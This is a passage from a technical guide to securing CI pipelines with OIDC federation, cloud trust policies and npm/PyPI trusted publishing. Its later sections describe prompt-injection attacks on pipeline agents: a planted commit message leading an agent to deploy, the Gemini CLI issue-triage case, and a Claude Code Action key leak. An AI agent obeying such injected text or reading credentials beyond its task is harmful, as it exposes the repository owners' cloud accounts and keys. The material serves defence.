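| ID token | Identifies the job to the cloud | Five minutes |
| Cloud session | Carries the permissions of the deploy role | Set at the cloud; one hour in this example |

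The five-minute limit applies only to the ID token, though people sometimes assume it covers the whole period of access. Spacelift's *Why does my GitHub OIDC token expire after 5 minutes* tells customers who hit this limit while using the company's infrastructure software to exchange the ID token promptly for Spacelift's own credential, which lasts ten hours. After the exchange, the ID token's expiry doesn't affect the session.

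The cloud provider sets the session's expiry when it issues the credential, and the end of the job does not change it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the credential as available only for the duration of the job, which is true of the copy on a GitHub-hosted runner because GitHub discards the machine. But if a session lasts an hour and the deployment takes four minutes, someone who copied the credential could keep using it for most of the hour. The team should therefore set the session to the shortest time its deployments need. Ending a session early requires a separate action at the cloud provider.

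The ID token and the request credential also need protection. PyPI warns that anyone who intercepts an ID token can keep exchanging it for new credentials until it expires. Anyone who has the request credential can obtain fresh ID tokens. If the request credential stops working when the job ends, then in the worst case an attacker obtains an ID token just as the job ends and exchanges it five minutes later for a one-hour session. The attacker's access could then last until 65 minutes after the job ends.

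### One permission for the whole job

GitHub gives the whole job permission to request ID tokens. Every step, including a build script, a third-party action or an agent, has access to the URL and request credential needed to get one. A login action makes it convenient to exchange the ID token for a short-lived credential, but any program in the job can make the same exchange.

Suppose the team added an agent to the deploy job to write release notes from the latest commit messages. The agent could obtain a cloud credential for the deploy role, even though nobody had given it one. If it ran before the login step, it could request its own ID token. If it ran after, it might not need to, because steps in a job can share the cloud credential, as GitHub explained when it launched the feature. An instruction planted in a commit message could then be enough to make the agent start a deployment. The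 agent should run in a separate job that has no ID-token permission.

Setting the permission at the top of the workflow file grants it to every job that does not set its own permissions, while setting it under a single job grants it only to that job. In shop/web, the deploy job has it, while the build, test and issue-sorting jobs do not.

Published examples differ in how much else the privileged job does. PyPI recommends that a publishing job have only two steps, one to fetch the finished files from a separate build job and one to upload them. The sample workflow from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses one job to install libraries, build the program, run the tests and publish, so code from any of those libraries can run in a job that has the right to publish. The sample does switch off package caching for releases, which removes one way for hostile files to get in. PyPI's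 arrangement is safer and requires only a second job and a file transfer between the two.

### The exposure arithmetic

If the shop replaces its stored cloud key every 90 days, someone who copies the key on the first day can use it for up to 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours.

With federation, each of the shop's ten daily deployments opens a one-hour session. If no two sessions overlap, they total 90 × 10 × 1 = 900 hours over the same 90 days, so a working deployment credential exists about 42% of the time instead of all of it. That improvement is modest. The larger gain is that every session has a different credential, so a stolen one works for at most one hour. With 15-minute sessions, the total would fall to 225 hours, and a stolen credential would work for at most 15 minutes.

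These limits apply to an attacker who copies a session once and then loses access to the pipeline. Federation does not decide who may request a session, so an attacker who controls what the deploy job executes can take a new one at every deployment and use all 900 hours.

An attacker may also need less than an hour. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the releases went through the project's legitimate OIDC arrangement with npm and that the publishing workflow was unmodified. Nobody had stolen an npm token, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

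The failure was in another workflow, which an outsider could start by opening a pull request. That workflow could write to a cache shared with the release workflow. When the release workflow restored the cache, the attacker's code ran during the tests, in a job that could obtain publishing rights. TanStack removed the unsafe workflow pattern, cleared its caches and tightened its publishing controls. Running the tests in a separate job would also have kept code that ran during them away from the credential, but the publishing job would still need assurance that the files it received were clean.

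Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection might have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. A shorter credential lifetime would have made little difference, since the attacker finished well within even a 15-minute limit.

### Publishing packages by the same method

Package registries call their version of federation "trusted publishing". The Python Package Index (PyPI) announced it in *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (2023), and npm followed in July 2025. A maintainer registers the repository, the name of the workflow file and, optionally, a deployment environment. The registry, in place of a cloud provider, then compares these with the claims in each ID token.

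According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, PyPI then verifies the signature, finds every project whose settings match the claims, and issues an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. The token covers all the matching projects, so if five packages trust the same workflow, one token can publish all five. This is convenient for related packages but increases the damage if somebody takes over the workflow.

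PyPI issues its own upload token instead of accepting the ID token directly, partly because PyPI tokens begin with "pypi-", so GitHub can recognise a leaked one in a public repository and PyPI can revoke it automatically. An ID token is hard to find because it looks like mostly random characters. When a maintainer sets up the arrangement for a GitHub project, PyPI also stores the permanent ID of the repository's owner, which protects against somebody else taking over an abandoned account name.

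GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes a change that lets an npm package have up to ten of these configurations. A release needs to match only one of them, so adding a strict configuration does not restrict what a looser one allows. By default, a new configuration can only stage a version, which means uploading it for a maintainer to approve. The maintainer must choose to allow direct publishing. A new configuration expires unless it is used to publish successfully within two days, and that first publish ties it to the repository's permanent identity.

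In the TanStack case, NVD lists extraction of the OIDC token from the runner among the weaknesses the attacker used, which contradicts the npm guide's claim that these short-lived credentials cannot be extracted or reused. PyPI gives maintainers better advice, which is to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". A person or program that should not have the upload token should not be able to start or change the workflow either. Larson, whose guidance for registries appears with the Open Source Security Foundation, calls trusted publishing "not a panacea", though more secure than long-lived tokens.

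### How GitLab differs

On GitLab, a job lists the ID tokens it needs under the keyword `id_tokens`, with an audience for each. When the job starts, GitLab creates the tokens and puts them in the job's environment variables. Steps in the job can read them, as on GitHub, but the audience is already fixed. The issuer is `https://gitlab.com`, and for a job on main the subject would be `project_path:shop/web:ref_type:branch:ref:main`. Other claims include permanent IDs for the project and its group, and the name of the environment.

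GitLab's tokens are less specific. PyPI warns that they identify the top-level pipeline file but not the job, so any job in a trusted pipeline can obtain a token that PyPI will accept. An agent that can push a branch on GitLab can also edit that file and add `id_tokens` to a job. The token will include the name of the agent's branch, so a cloud's trust policy can reject it. The npm form for GitLab projects has no branch field, so a team publishing to npm should require a protected environment that the agent's branch cannot use.

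PyPI also recognises a GitLab group by its name alone. If the group's owner deletes it and somebody else creates one with the same name, PyPI will accept the new owner's tokens, so a team should remove its trusted publishers before it gives up a group name.

### Removing the old key

Setting up federation does not disable the key that the shop used before. The cloud still accepts it, and GitHub still gives it to any job that names it. If the team leaves the key in the repository's secrets, an attacker can use it instead of an ID token. The key works from any machine and the trust policy does not apply to it, so restricting the deploy job protects the shop much less while the key remains. The 2,160 hours of exposure also remain.

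Registries work the same way by default. The current npm guide says that npm accepts releases from an authorised workflow as well as ones made with tokens or by hand. This corrects GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), which told maintainers that npm would accept releases only from the workflow they had authorised. To refuse tokens, a maintainer has to choose the package setting that requires two-factor authentication and disallows tokens, and trusted publishing keeps working under that setting.

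Long-lived tokens can remain in use after a project has partly moved to short-lived credentials, as happened with axios, a JavaScript library that 174,000 other packages depend on. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over an axios maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions without going through the project's pipeline. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the project had set up trusted publishing for its 1.x versions, while 0.x still relied on a long-lived token. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker published with a long-lived token, and the 1.x workflow was also still passing one to npm. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

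The leftover token was probably only part of the cause. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, relays the maintainer's account that the attacker tricked him into giving access to his computer. An attacker with that access may be able to use the maintainer's logged-in session instead of a token, so disallowing tokens might not have been enough to stop the attack.

Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, so a project that released test versions from a second workflow might have needed to keep an old token for it. Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens* describes how one software organisation deleted the npm tokens from its pipeline after moving to trusted publishing.

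For shop/web, the safest order is:

1. Deploy once through federation, and check in the cloud's log that the deploy role made the change. If the workflow still passes the old key, a successful deployment does not prove that federation works.
2. Remove the key from the workflow file and delete the stored secret from GitHub.
3. Disable the key at the cloud. This is the step that stops copies on laptops, in old logs or in other repositories from working.
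4. After a few normal deployments, delete the disabled key. The delay gives the team time to discover any forgotten script that depended on it.

A project may still need a stored secret for other purposes. For example, npm's trusted publishing does not cover installing private packages, and npm recommends a read-only token for that.

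## Writing the cloud trust policy so that only the deployment job qualifies

Once the old key is gone, the cloud's trust policy determines which jobs get deployment rights. GitHub signs an ID token for any job in any repository that has permission to request one, so a loosely written policy can give the deploy role to a job that the coding agent controls.

### Five subjects and three policies

Most trust policies check the subject claim, so the team can test a draft on paper by writing out the subjects that different jobs would present. Suppose the shop also has a repository called shop/docs for its help pages, and both repositories use GitHub's current subject format. The coding agent is working on a branch called agent/price. The team is considering three rules, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters:

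- Everything under shop: `repo:shop@1234/*`
- Everything in shop/web: `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:*`
- The production environment only: `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production`

| Job | Subject | Everything under shop | Everything in shop/web | Production only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shop/web, production environment | `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
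| shop/web, main branch | `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| shop/web, pull request | `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:pull_request` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| shop/web, agent's branch | `repo:shop@1234/web@5678:ref:refs/heads/agent/price` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| shop/docs, main branch | `repo:shop@1234/docs@9012:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
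| Subjects accepted | | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The rule for everything under shop lets anyone who can change a workflow in shop/docs deploy the shop. The team probably guards that repository less carefully, because a mistake there normally affects only a help page. The rule for everything in shop/web excludes shop/docs but accepts jobs from pull requests and the agent's branch, which run the agent's code before anyone has read it. Those jobs currently lack permission to request an ID token, but that protection depends on every workflow file in the repository staying correct.

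An exact match on the main branch would be weaker than the production rule, even though it would also accept only one of the five subjects. GitHub runs a workflow on the default branch when an issue or a schedule starts it, so the issue-sorting job would present the main-branch subject. If somebody later gave that job the ID-token permission, its agent could obtain the deploy role.

A rule must also match the subject format the repository uses. The older rule `repo:shop/*` accepts none of these subjects, because an @ now follows `shop` where the rule has a slash. An administrator rushing to restore deployments might shorten the rule to `repo:shop*`, which would accept jobs from any account whose name begins with "shop". GitHub provides a preview of the new subject prefix and an action that prints the claims a job would send, so the team can copy the exact value.

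### How an environment hides the branch

When a job specifies an environment, its subject no longer includes the branch. A job on the agent/price branch that specifies the production environment therefore has the same subject as the real deploy job, and even the strictest of the three rules accepts it.

The coding agent cannot add such a job because its token lacks the workflow permission. A developer's local agent might be able to if it uses her login. If the deploy workflow has a manual trigger, any person or agent that can start it can choose which branch it runs from, and so could deploy unreviewed code without changing the workflow file.

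The team can close this gap on GitHub by allowing only the main branch to deploy to the production environment. GitHub then blocks any job on another branch that names production. The Amazon Web Services guide *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* strongly recommends this restriction. A new environment has no branch restriction, so a policy that relies on the name "production" is not safe until an administrator adds the restriction.

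The cloud can check the branch as well, because the `ref` claim still contains it. AWS (2026) added support for GitHub's own claims in trust policies in an announcement dated 2 February. If the shop uses AWS, its policy can include these conditions:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
      "repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:ref":
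      "refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud":
      "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The long prefix is the issuer's address, and the audience is the value that jobs request when they log in to AWS. All three conditions must hold. A job on the agent's branch could still have the right subject, but its `ref` would be `refs/heads/agent/price`, so AWS would refuse it.

Both checks are worth using because one mistake or stolen login is less likely to remove both. A repository administrator can change the environment's settings on GitHub, but changing the trust policy requires rights in the cloud account. The `ref` check cannot replace the environment, because a job started by an issue also has main in that claim. Neither check proves that anyone reviewed the code on main, so review still depends on the branch rules.

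### Requiring a particular reusable workflow

The policy now accepts any job on main that names the production environment, whichever workflow file contains it. The team can narrow it further by requiring a reusable workflow, a workflow file that other workflows call instead of copying its steps.

Suppose the team moves the deploy job into a new repository, shop/release, where the coding agent has no write access. The workflow in shop/web now only calls it. GitHub adds a claim called `job_workflow_ref` to the ID token, giving the path and branch of the called file, and one more line inside the `StringEquals` block makes AWS check it:

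```
"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:job_workflow_ref":
  "shop/release/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main"
```

If a hostile workflow now reached main in shop/web, its own jobs could not obtain the deploy role, but it could still call the approved workflow, which would run the steps written in shop/release. Those steps therefore have to be safe for any caller. If one of them runs a deploy script from shop/web, the agent can still influence the deployment by changing that script, and the extra condition adds little protection.

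The policy must still check the calling repository, because `job_workflow_ref` identifies only the file being called. Without the subject condition, a job in shop/docs could call the same workflow and qualify. If shop/release were public, a stranger's repository might qualify too. GitHub documents a subject made up of this claim alone, so that a large company can make all its repositories deploy the same way, but that is too loose for a role that deploys one service.

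The workflow path should name one file. Microsoft's *Set up a Flexible Federated identity credential (preview)* (2026) gives an example rule for Azure that accepts any workflow file in a chosen repository's workflows directory on the main branch. In shop/release, a rule like that would let a test workflow obtain the deploy role.

Some clouds can check only the subject. For these, an administrator can tell GitHub to build a longer subject from the repository, the environment or branch, and the reusable workflow:

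```
repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production:job_workflow_ref:shop/release/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main
```

This template changes the subject of every job in the repository, so any other trust policy written for the default format will stop working. GitHub advises adding the matching condition in the cloud before applying the template. An organisation can define one template for all its repositories, but the template takes effect only in repositories that opt in.

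### What each cloud can check

The three large clouds differ in which claims they can test. Azure has a standard version of the feature and a "flexible" one that is still in preview.

| Check | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure, standard | Azure, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wildcard or pattern in the subject | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Branch, apart from the subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |
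| Environment, apart from the subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reusable workflow | Yes | Yes | Only within the subject | Yes |
| Permanent repository ID | Yes | Yes | Only within the subject | Yes |
| Event that started the run | No | Yes | No | No |

**AWS** can check ten of GitHub's custom claims, but some are weaker than they appear. AWS suggests using `workflow` to limit access to specific workflows, but this claim contains only the workflow's display name, which anyone writing another workflow file can reuse. AWS's sample policy also checks `actor_id`, the permanent ID of the account that started the run. In shop/web, that condition would stop deployments whenever a different colleague merged the pull request. A team that copies the sample also needs to add a subject condition, which the sample lacks even though AWS's documentation elsewhere requires one for GitHub.

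**Google Cloud** can use any claim in the token. An administrator first maps the claims she needs to attributes, then writes a condition that every token must satisfy:

```
assertion.repository_id == '5678' &&
assertion.environment == 'production' &&
assertion.ref == 'refs/heads/main' &&
assertion.event_name == 'push'
```

The last line excludes runs started by hand. A team that uses a manual trigger to restore an earlier version would have to omit that line or give the restore job a separate identity.

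A job that passes this condition still has no access until the administrator separately grants it, either to a particular subject or to every identity with a given attribute. The basic condition in Google Cloud's guide accepts everything under one GitHub organisation. That makes sense if many repositories share the setup, but the grant must then be narrower. If the shop granted deployment rights to every identity from shop/web, it would again accept four of the five subjects, so a reviewer needs to read the condition and the grant together.

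Google also limits the subject it stores to 127 characters. The longer subject shown above, which includes the reusable workflow, fits at 121 characters only because the example IDs are short. With a nine-digit owner ID and a ten-digit repository ID, it would have 132. On Google Cloud, it is therefore simpler to keep the default subject and check `job_workflow_ref` separately.

Azure's standard trust policy compares the whole subject with one stored value. Microsoft's *Configure an app to trust an external identity provider* says that Azure does not support patterns for branches or tags. This rules out careless wildcards, but Azure cannot check the branch of a job that names an environment, so the branch restriction on GitHub's side is essential for such jobs.

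The flexible version accepts an expression with several conditions. Microsoft's *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)* (2026) lists four GitHub claims that it can test: the subject, the reusable workflow, the repository ID and the owner ID. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), from a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, records that an expression for GitHub must test the subject and at least one of the two IDs. For the shop, it could read:

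```
claims['sub'] eq 'repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production'
and claims['repository_id'] eq '5678'
and claims['job_workflow_ref'] eq
  'shop/release/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main'
```

Azure still cannot check the branch of shop/web here, because the branch in the last line belongs to shop/release. Microsoft supports flexible credentials only on application objects (its records for registered programs), so some existing Azure identities cannot use them.

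GitLab avoids the environment problem because its subject keeps the branch even when a job names an environment. For projects on gitlab.com, but not on self-managed GitLab installations, AWS can also check the permanent project ID and whether the branch is protected. Google Cloud can check the environment as well.

### Wildcards and missing conditions

Loose policies are easy to create by accident. The AWS console's form for creating a GitHub role requires an organisation but makes the repository and branch optional, and AWS fills each empty field with a wildcard. An administrator who enters only "shop" gets a rule that covers everything in the shop organisation. The form also has no field for an environment, so the team has to edit the policy afterwards to add one.

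Boost Security's *Sleeper Squats* describes repository-wide wildcards in trust policies as extremely common and organisation-wide ones as even more common. This is the company's impression from its own work, and it gives no counts, but the claim is plausible because a wildcard saves a team from changing the policy each time it adds a branch or repository.

A large organisation may have good reason to want one rule to cover many repositories. Instead of a wildcard, it can use GitHub's custom properties, which are labels that administrators define and attach to repositories. GitHub can include these labels in ID tokens, so a policy on Google Cloud could accept only repositories labelled as belonging to the payments team. AWS has no separate condition for the labels, but GitHub can put them in the subject. Anyone who can set the label can then give a repository access to the role, so the organisation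 also needs to restrict who can set it.

A policy with no subject condition is worse than any of the three rules, because it accepts jobs from anywhere on GitHub. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reports that several groups of researchers found companies whose roles had such policies in 2023. Any GitHub user could have run a workflow to get those companies' cloud credentials.

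AWS now refuses to save a GitHub role if the subject condition is missing or contains only wildcards. Based on AWS's description, the check would still accept `repo:*`, which matches the default subject of every repository on GitHub. The check runs only when somebody creates or edits a policy. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* states that it does not apply to existing policies, so an unsafe role from several years ago may still work.

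The team should read the trust policy of every role that accepts GitHub's tokens, including roles nobody remembers using. An AWS role accepts a token if any one statement in its policy allows it, so a loose statement left over from testing can admit tokens that a strict one beside it would not. AWS also supports GitHub's claims in resource control policies, which set limits across a company's accounts. The shop could use one to refuse GitHub tokens from any owner except number 1234, and this limit would cover forgotten roles too.

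### Repository names that change hands

An exact match on names alone can also fail, because anyone who takes over an abandoned account name can present the same subjects. Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, took the GitHub account names from the trust policies of thousands of cloud environments, using data held by his employer, Astrix Security, and checked whether each name was still in use. Anyone could register 14% of the names in AWS policies and 24% of those in Azure policies. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted a repository under each abandoned name.

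An outsider would also need to know which cloud role to ask for. Skverer searched public workflow files and found about 10,000 that used federation with a large cloud provider. About 13% of them included the identifier of the cloud identity. He estimates that about eight roles a month become open to takeover by someone using only public information.

These figures show how often companies forget to remove roles, but not how much harm would follow. The percentages are based on names instead of roles, and Skverer does not report what the affected roles could do or whether anyone had misused them. Astrix also sells a product that finds such roles. Even so, removing a forgotten role takes little work and disrupts no legitimate user.

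GitHub's permanent IDs close this gap, but its first format for them had another flaw. In April 2026, GitHub joined each name to its ID with a hyphen, which account names can also contain. Boost Security realised that if the real account was shop with ID 1234, somebody could register an account called shop-1234 and present the same subject prefix, as long as the new account still used the older format. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later replaced the hyphen with @, which account names cannot contain. Boost Security found no evidence of any attacks. Any policy written that day with a hyphen before the ID needs correcting.

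A team that cannot yet switch an older repository to the new subject format can keep the existing subject and add a condition on `repository_id` if the cloud supports one. For teams switching on Azure, Microsoft advises creating a credential for the new subject, testing it while the old one still works, and then removing the old one. If a team forgets to remove the old credential, the cloud will keep trusting a name that someone else may later own.

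Other pipeline services have had the same weakness. According to AWS, since a change on 1 June 2026 GitLab no longer issues tokens for a new project at a path where an earlier project received them. Buildkite lets a new customer take a deleted organisation's short name immediately. AWS recommends conditions on permanent IDs for both services.

### What a job can do with the role

The trust policy does not limit what a job can do once it has the role. If the shop's deploy role had administrator permissions, a single hostile deployment could delete the database, create new accounts or rewrite the trust policy.

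The permissions that cause the most trouble are those that let a job gain further permissions. A deploy job on AWS may need to attach a role to the container it starts, so the shop's program can reach its database. If the deploy role can attach any role in the account, the job could start a container with administrator rights and act through it. The administrator should name the one role the job may attach. AWS also offers a permissions boundary, which caps what a role can do even if somebody later gives it a broader policy.

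Setup tools can also grant too much access. When a team uses Azure DevOps, Microsoft's pipeline service, to connect a pipeline to Azure, the connection automatically gets access to the chosen Azure subscription. Google Cloud recommends removing or reducing that access if the team needs the connection only to prove the pipeline's identity to Google. For its own cloud, Google recommends giving each workload a dedicated service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person.

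### The Gemini CLI case

Google used Gemini CLI, its open-source AI coding agent, to sort issues in the tool's own public repository. In June 2026, the security company Pillar Security told Google that the agent's service account had overly broad permissions. In *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published that August, Lisichkin (2026) explains how three weaknesses combined.

The issue-sorting job logged in to Google Cloud through federation, and the login step saved a credential file on the runner. Any program that could read the file while the job was running could get access as the job's service account. The agent ran in the same job and read issues that anyone could file. A faulty setting had also disabled the limits on its tools, so it could run any command.

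The service account had far more power than it needed to sort issues. It could create credentials for every other service account in the project, a permission Google calls Service Account Token Creator. One of those accounts, the default identity for virtual machines, had the Editor role, which can change most resources in a project. Someone with no access to the repository could therefore have gone from filing an issue to controlling most of the project.

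A stricter trust policy would not have stopped this attack, because the job that requested access was the one Google meant to accept. The attack depended on the agent running where it could reach the credential, and on the service account's permissions. If the account had been allowed only to sort issues and send usage data, the attacker would have gained much less from the same prompt injection.

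Google's fixes were to tighten the restrictions on the agent's tools, add the credential file to a list of files that Gemini CLI ignores, and limit the impersonation permission to a single service account. Limiting the permission is the most dependable fix because it holds whatever the agent does. The ignore list applies only to the agent, so other programs in the job can still read the file on the runner.

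The excessive permission came from a setup script that Google supplied with its official action for running Gemini CLI in workflows, so other organisations may have the same grant in their own projects. Correcting the script does not remove grants it has already made. Anyone who ran it before mid-June 2026 should check for a service account with the project-wide Token Creator role.

Lisichkin ran the full attack on his own copy of the workflow, not on Google's. To test the permissions separately from whether the model would refuse, he relaxed the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) so that it would reliably attempt the command. The result shows that the permissions allowed the attack, but not how often the agent would have attempted the command under its normal instructions. In an earlier attempt that relied on the agent to repeat the credential, he recovered only about 900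 of more than 3,000 characters.

A member of Google's vulnerability reward team confirmed that the real service account had the excessive permission. But Google explained that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, so Editor rights there would not have given an attacker control of Google's other systems. An organisation that ran the same script in its main project would have put much more at risk.

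The shop could face the same choice if it replaced the issue-sorting agent's model key with federation. The agent's job would need its own service account, with permission to call the model but not to impersonate other accounts. The job still couldn't assume the deploy role, because its token's subject ends with the main branch instead of the production environment.

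## Running an agent inside a pipeline without its secrets

The job that runs shop/web's issue-sorting agent cannot assume the deploy role, but it still holds a model key and a token that can edit issues while the agent reads issues filed by strangers. The team can remove both credentials from the agent's job and still get its issues labelled if it splits the work into a job that reads and a job that writes.

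### A job that proposes and a job that acts

The first job, `propose`, runs the agent with read-only access and returns a list of suggested labels. The second, `apply`, contains no agent, only a short script that checks the list and adds the labels. These lines of the workflow file keep the two apart:

```
permissions: {}

jobs:
  propose:
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    outputs:
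      proposal: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.proposal }}

  apply:
    needs: propose
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: write
    env:
      ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
      PROPOSAL: ${{ needs.propose.outputs.proposal }}
```

The empty `permissions` line at the top removes every permission that a job does not declare. Neither job declares `id-token: write`, so the agent cannot request an ID token, and neither references a stored secret. The workflow passes the proposal to `apply` in an environment variable. Inserting it directly into a shell command could let the shell run part of it as code.

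The agent has to answer in a fixed format, such as `{"labels": ["bug", "checkout"]}`. The script in `apply` accepts the answer only if:

- it is valid JSON, a common text format for data, with that one field and no others
- it contains at most three labels
- every label is on a list of twelve that the team keeps on main.

If a check fails, the script changes nothing and a person sorts the issue. The script takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so the agent cannot redirect its labels to another issue. The list should exclude any label that starts the coding agent.

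A fixed format also limits what the agent can leak through its answer. If the agent can choose up to three of twelve labels, there are 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 possible proposals, or about eight bits of information per issue. An agent that obtained a random 40-character key would need around 30 issues to leak it this way, while a single free-text comment could contain the whole key. However, the agent can no longer reply to customers in its own words. If the team wants replies, the agent can choose from a few prepared texts and `apply` can post its choice.

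The agent's job can also send data out by connecting to any address on the internet or, in a public repository, by writing to its log, which anyone can read. So `propose` must hold nothing worth stealing. The theft of its read-only token would do little harm in a public repository, where everyone can already see the code, but in a private one it would let an outsider read the code until the job ends and the token expires.

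The inventory also listed a cache as a possible route from this agent to the build job. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that closes this route by default. When a workflow runs on an event that people without write access can trigger, it can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that a workflow can opt out by declaring a cache mode that permits writing, so the team should search its workflow files for that setting.

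### How a stranger's text reaches a later script

Splitting the job does not help much without the check on the proposal. The OpenAI issue-labelling workflow already had two jobs but lacked this check.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and influences how the agent uses them. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences the model's answer, and a later script uses that answer as if a maintainer had written it. Prompt-to-Script doesn't require an agent, only a model that can return text.

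The researchers built a program that searches workflow files for both patterns without running the workflows. It marks any text that an outsider controls and follows it through variables, job outputs and scripts. When marked text enters a prompt, the program marks the model's answer too. It then discards paths that an outsider could not use, for example because the workflow first checks who opened the issue.

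The program flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows, and manual review confirmed 496 as exploitable. Of these, 419 were Prompt-to-Script and 103 were Prompt-to-Agent, with 26 in both groups. In 429 cases, the text came from the title or body of an issue, which shop/web's agent also reads.

About 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed flaw. The researchers confirmed these flaws by reading the workflows, not by attacking live repositories, so some may be harder to exploit in practice. The result also depends heavily on GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, because it appears in 393 of the 496 cases.

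Ordinary workflow scanners miss most of these flaws. Wang and colleagues tried four existing tools. The best found 78 of the 496 flaws, and none found a Prompt-to-Script flaw. The comparison favours their program, because all 496 came from its reports. When they sampled 400 warnings that only the other tools had produced, they found 13 real flaws that their program had missed.

Of the 1,033 reusable AI-related actions that the researchers examined, only 21 let a workflow's author specify which users may start the model. Even Google's action for running Gemini CLI had no such check by default, and its official example workflow contained a flaw until the researchers reported it. When an action does offer a check, that check seems to provide much of the protection. Among 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach something sensitive, 362 had an effective guard, and the action provided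 the only guard in 306 of those.

Checking who triggered the issue-sorting agent would be the wrong control, because the agent is meant to read what strangers write. Wang and colleagues also recommend giving the agent only the issue number and letting it fetch the text with a narrow command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads it, so prompt injection remains possible. They do not count a warning in the prompt as a guard, because the same model that reads the hostile text has to interpret the warning. Their advice to validate the agent's answer against a strict list is more dependable, and `apply` implements it.

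### Where to keep the model key

The agent in `propose` has to call a model, and teams usually pass it a key from the stored secrets. GitHub says Copilot's command-line tool can now run in a workflow on the built-in repository token, so teams no longer have to store a personal token for it. Other vendors' agents generally still need a key, and the team has to decide which processes can read it.

A flaw that Microsoft described in June 2026 shows why filtering an agent's tools is a fragile defense. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs Claude inside a pipeline job. When people without write access can start the workflow, the action removes credentials from the environment of any shell command the agent runs. But the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the main process, where this protection did not apply, so it could read the model key from that process's environment.

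Microsoft's researchers confirmed the flaw in their own test workflow with the shell protection switched on. An instruction planted in untrusted text led the agent to read the key and reveal it. GitHub's secret scanner, which redacts credentials from logs and comments, did not detect the key in the form the agent wrote it. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128, which stops the file-reading tool from opening some sensitive system files.

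The fix closes this route but leaves the key in a process that the agent's tools can partly reach. Each new tool will need its own protection, and one omission would expose the key again. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports leaks from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. GitHub initially called the problem in its own agent a known architectural limitation.

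A safer design keeps the key in a separate process or container that the agent cannot inspect, and that process forwards the agent's requests to the model. Anyone who controls the agent can still use the model but cannot copy the key. Microsoft also recommends using a different key for each workflow and setting alerts for unusual use. A spending limit at the model's supplier would cap the bill if an outsider used the agent to make many requests.

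### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub offers a ready-made version of this arrangement called Agentic Workflows. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to a copy of GitHub's announcements in RSS Parrot's *actions Archives* (2026). The team describes the agent's task and its limits, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow with explicit permissions. When the workflow runs, it starts several containers on the runner:

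| Container | What it does | What it keeps from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs Claude, Codex or Copilot | |
| Firewall | Carries the agent's internet traffic and blocks any address that is not on the team's list | Access to the rest of the internet |
| API proxy | Forwards requests to the model | The model key |
| Tool gateway | Starts the servers for the agent's tools, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software | The credentials for those tools |

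The gap that Microsoft found would matter much less in this design. The agent could use any tool to read a file or an environment variable, but the model key would still be in a different container.

To do useful programming work, an agent needs the compilers, scripts and other software already on the machine, and giving it that access conflicts with keeping secrets from it. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to the runner's file system and covers selected paths with empty directories. This protection depends on covering every path that contains a credential. If an earlier step in the job leaves a key in an unusual place, the agent may be able to read it.

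Agentic Workflows also stages the agent's writes. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can only add its proposed changes to a buffer. After it exits, a series of fixed checks decides what GitHub will receive:

1. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change the agent may make, such as creating issues or comments.
2. The author sets a maximum number, for example three pull requests per run.
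3. The checks examine the content and remove unwanted material such as web addresses and secrets.

This is a general form of the split between `propose` and `apply`. Staging with content filters lets an agent write free text instead of choosing from a list of twelve labels, but a filter can only remove secrets that it detects. Microsoft's test is a reason not to rely on filters alone. Withholding secrets from the agent is a stronger protection because the agent then has none to put in the text.

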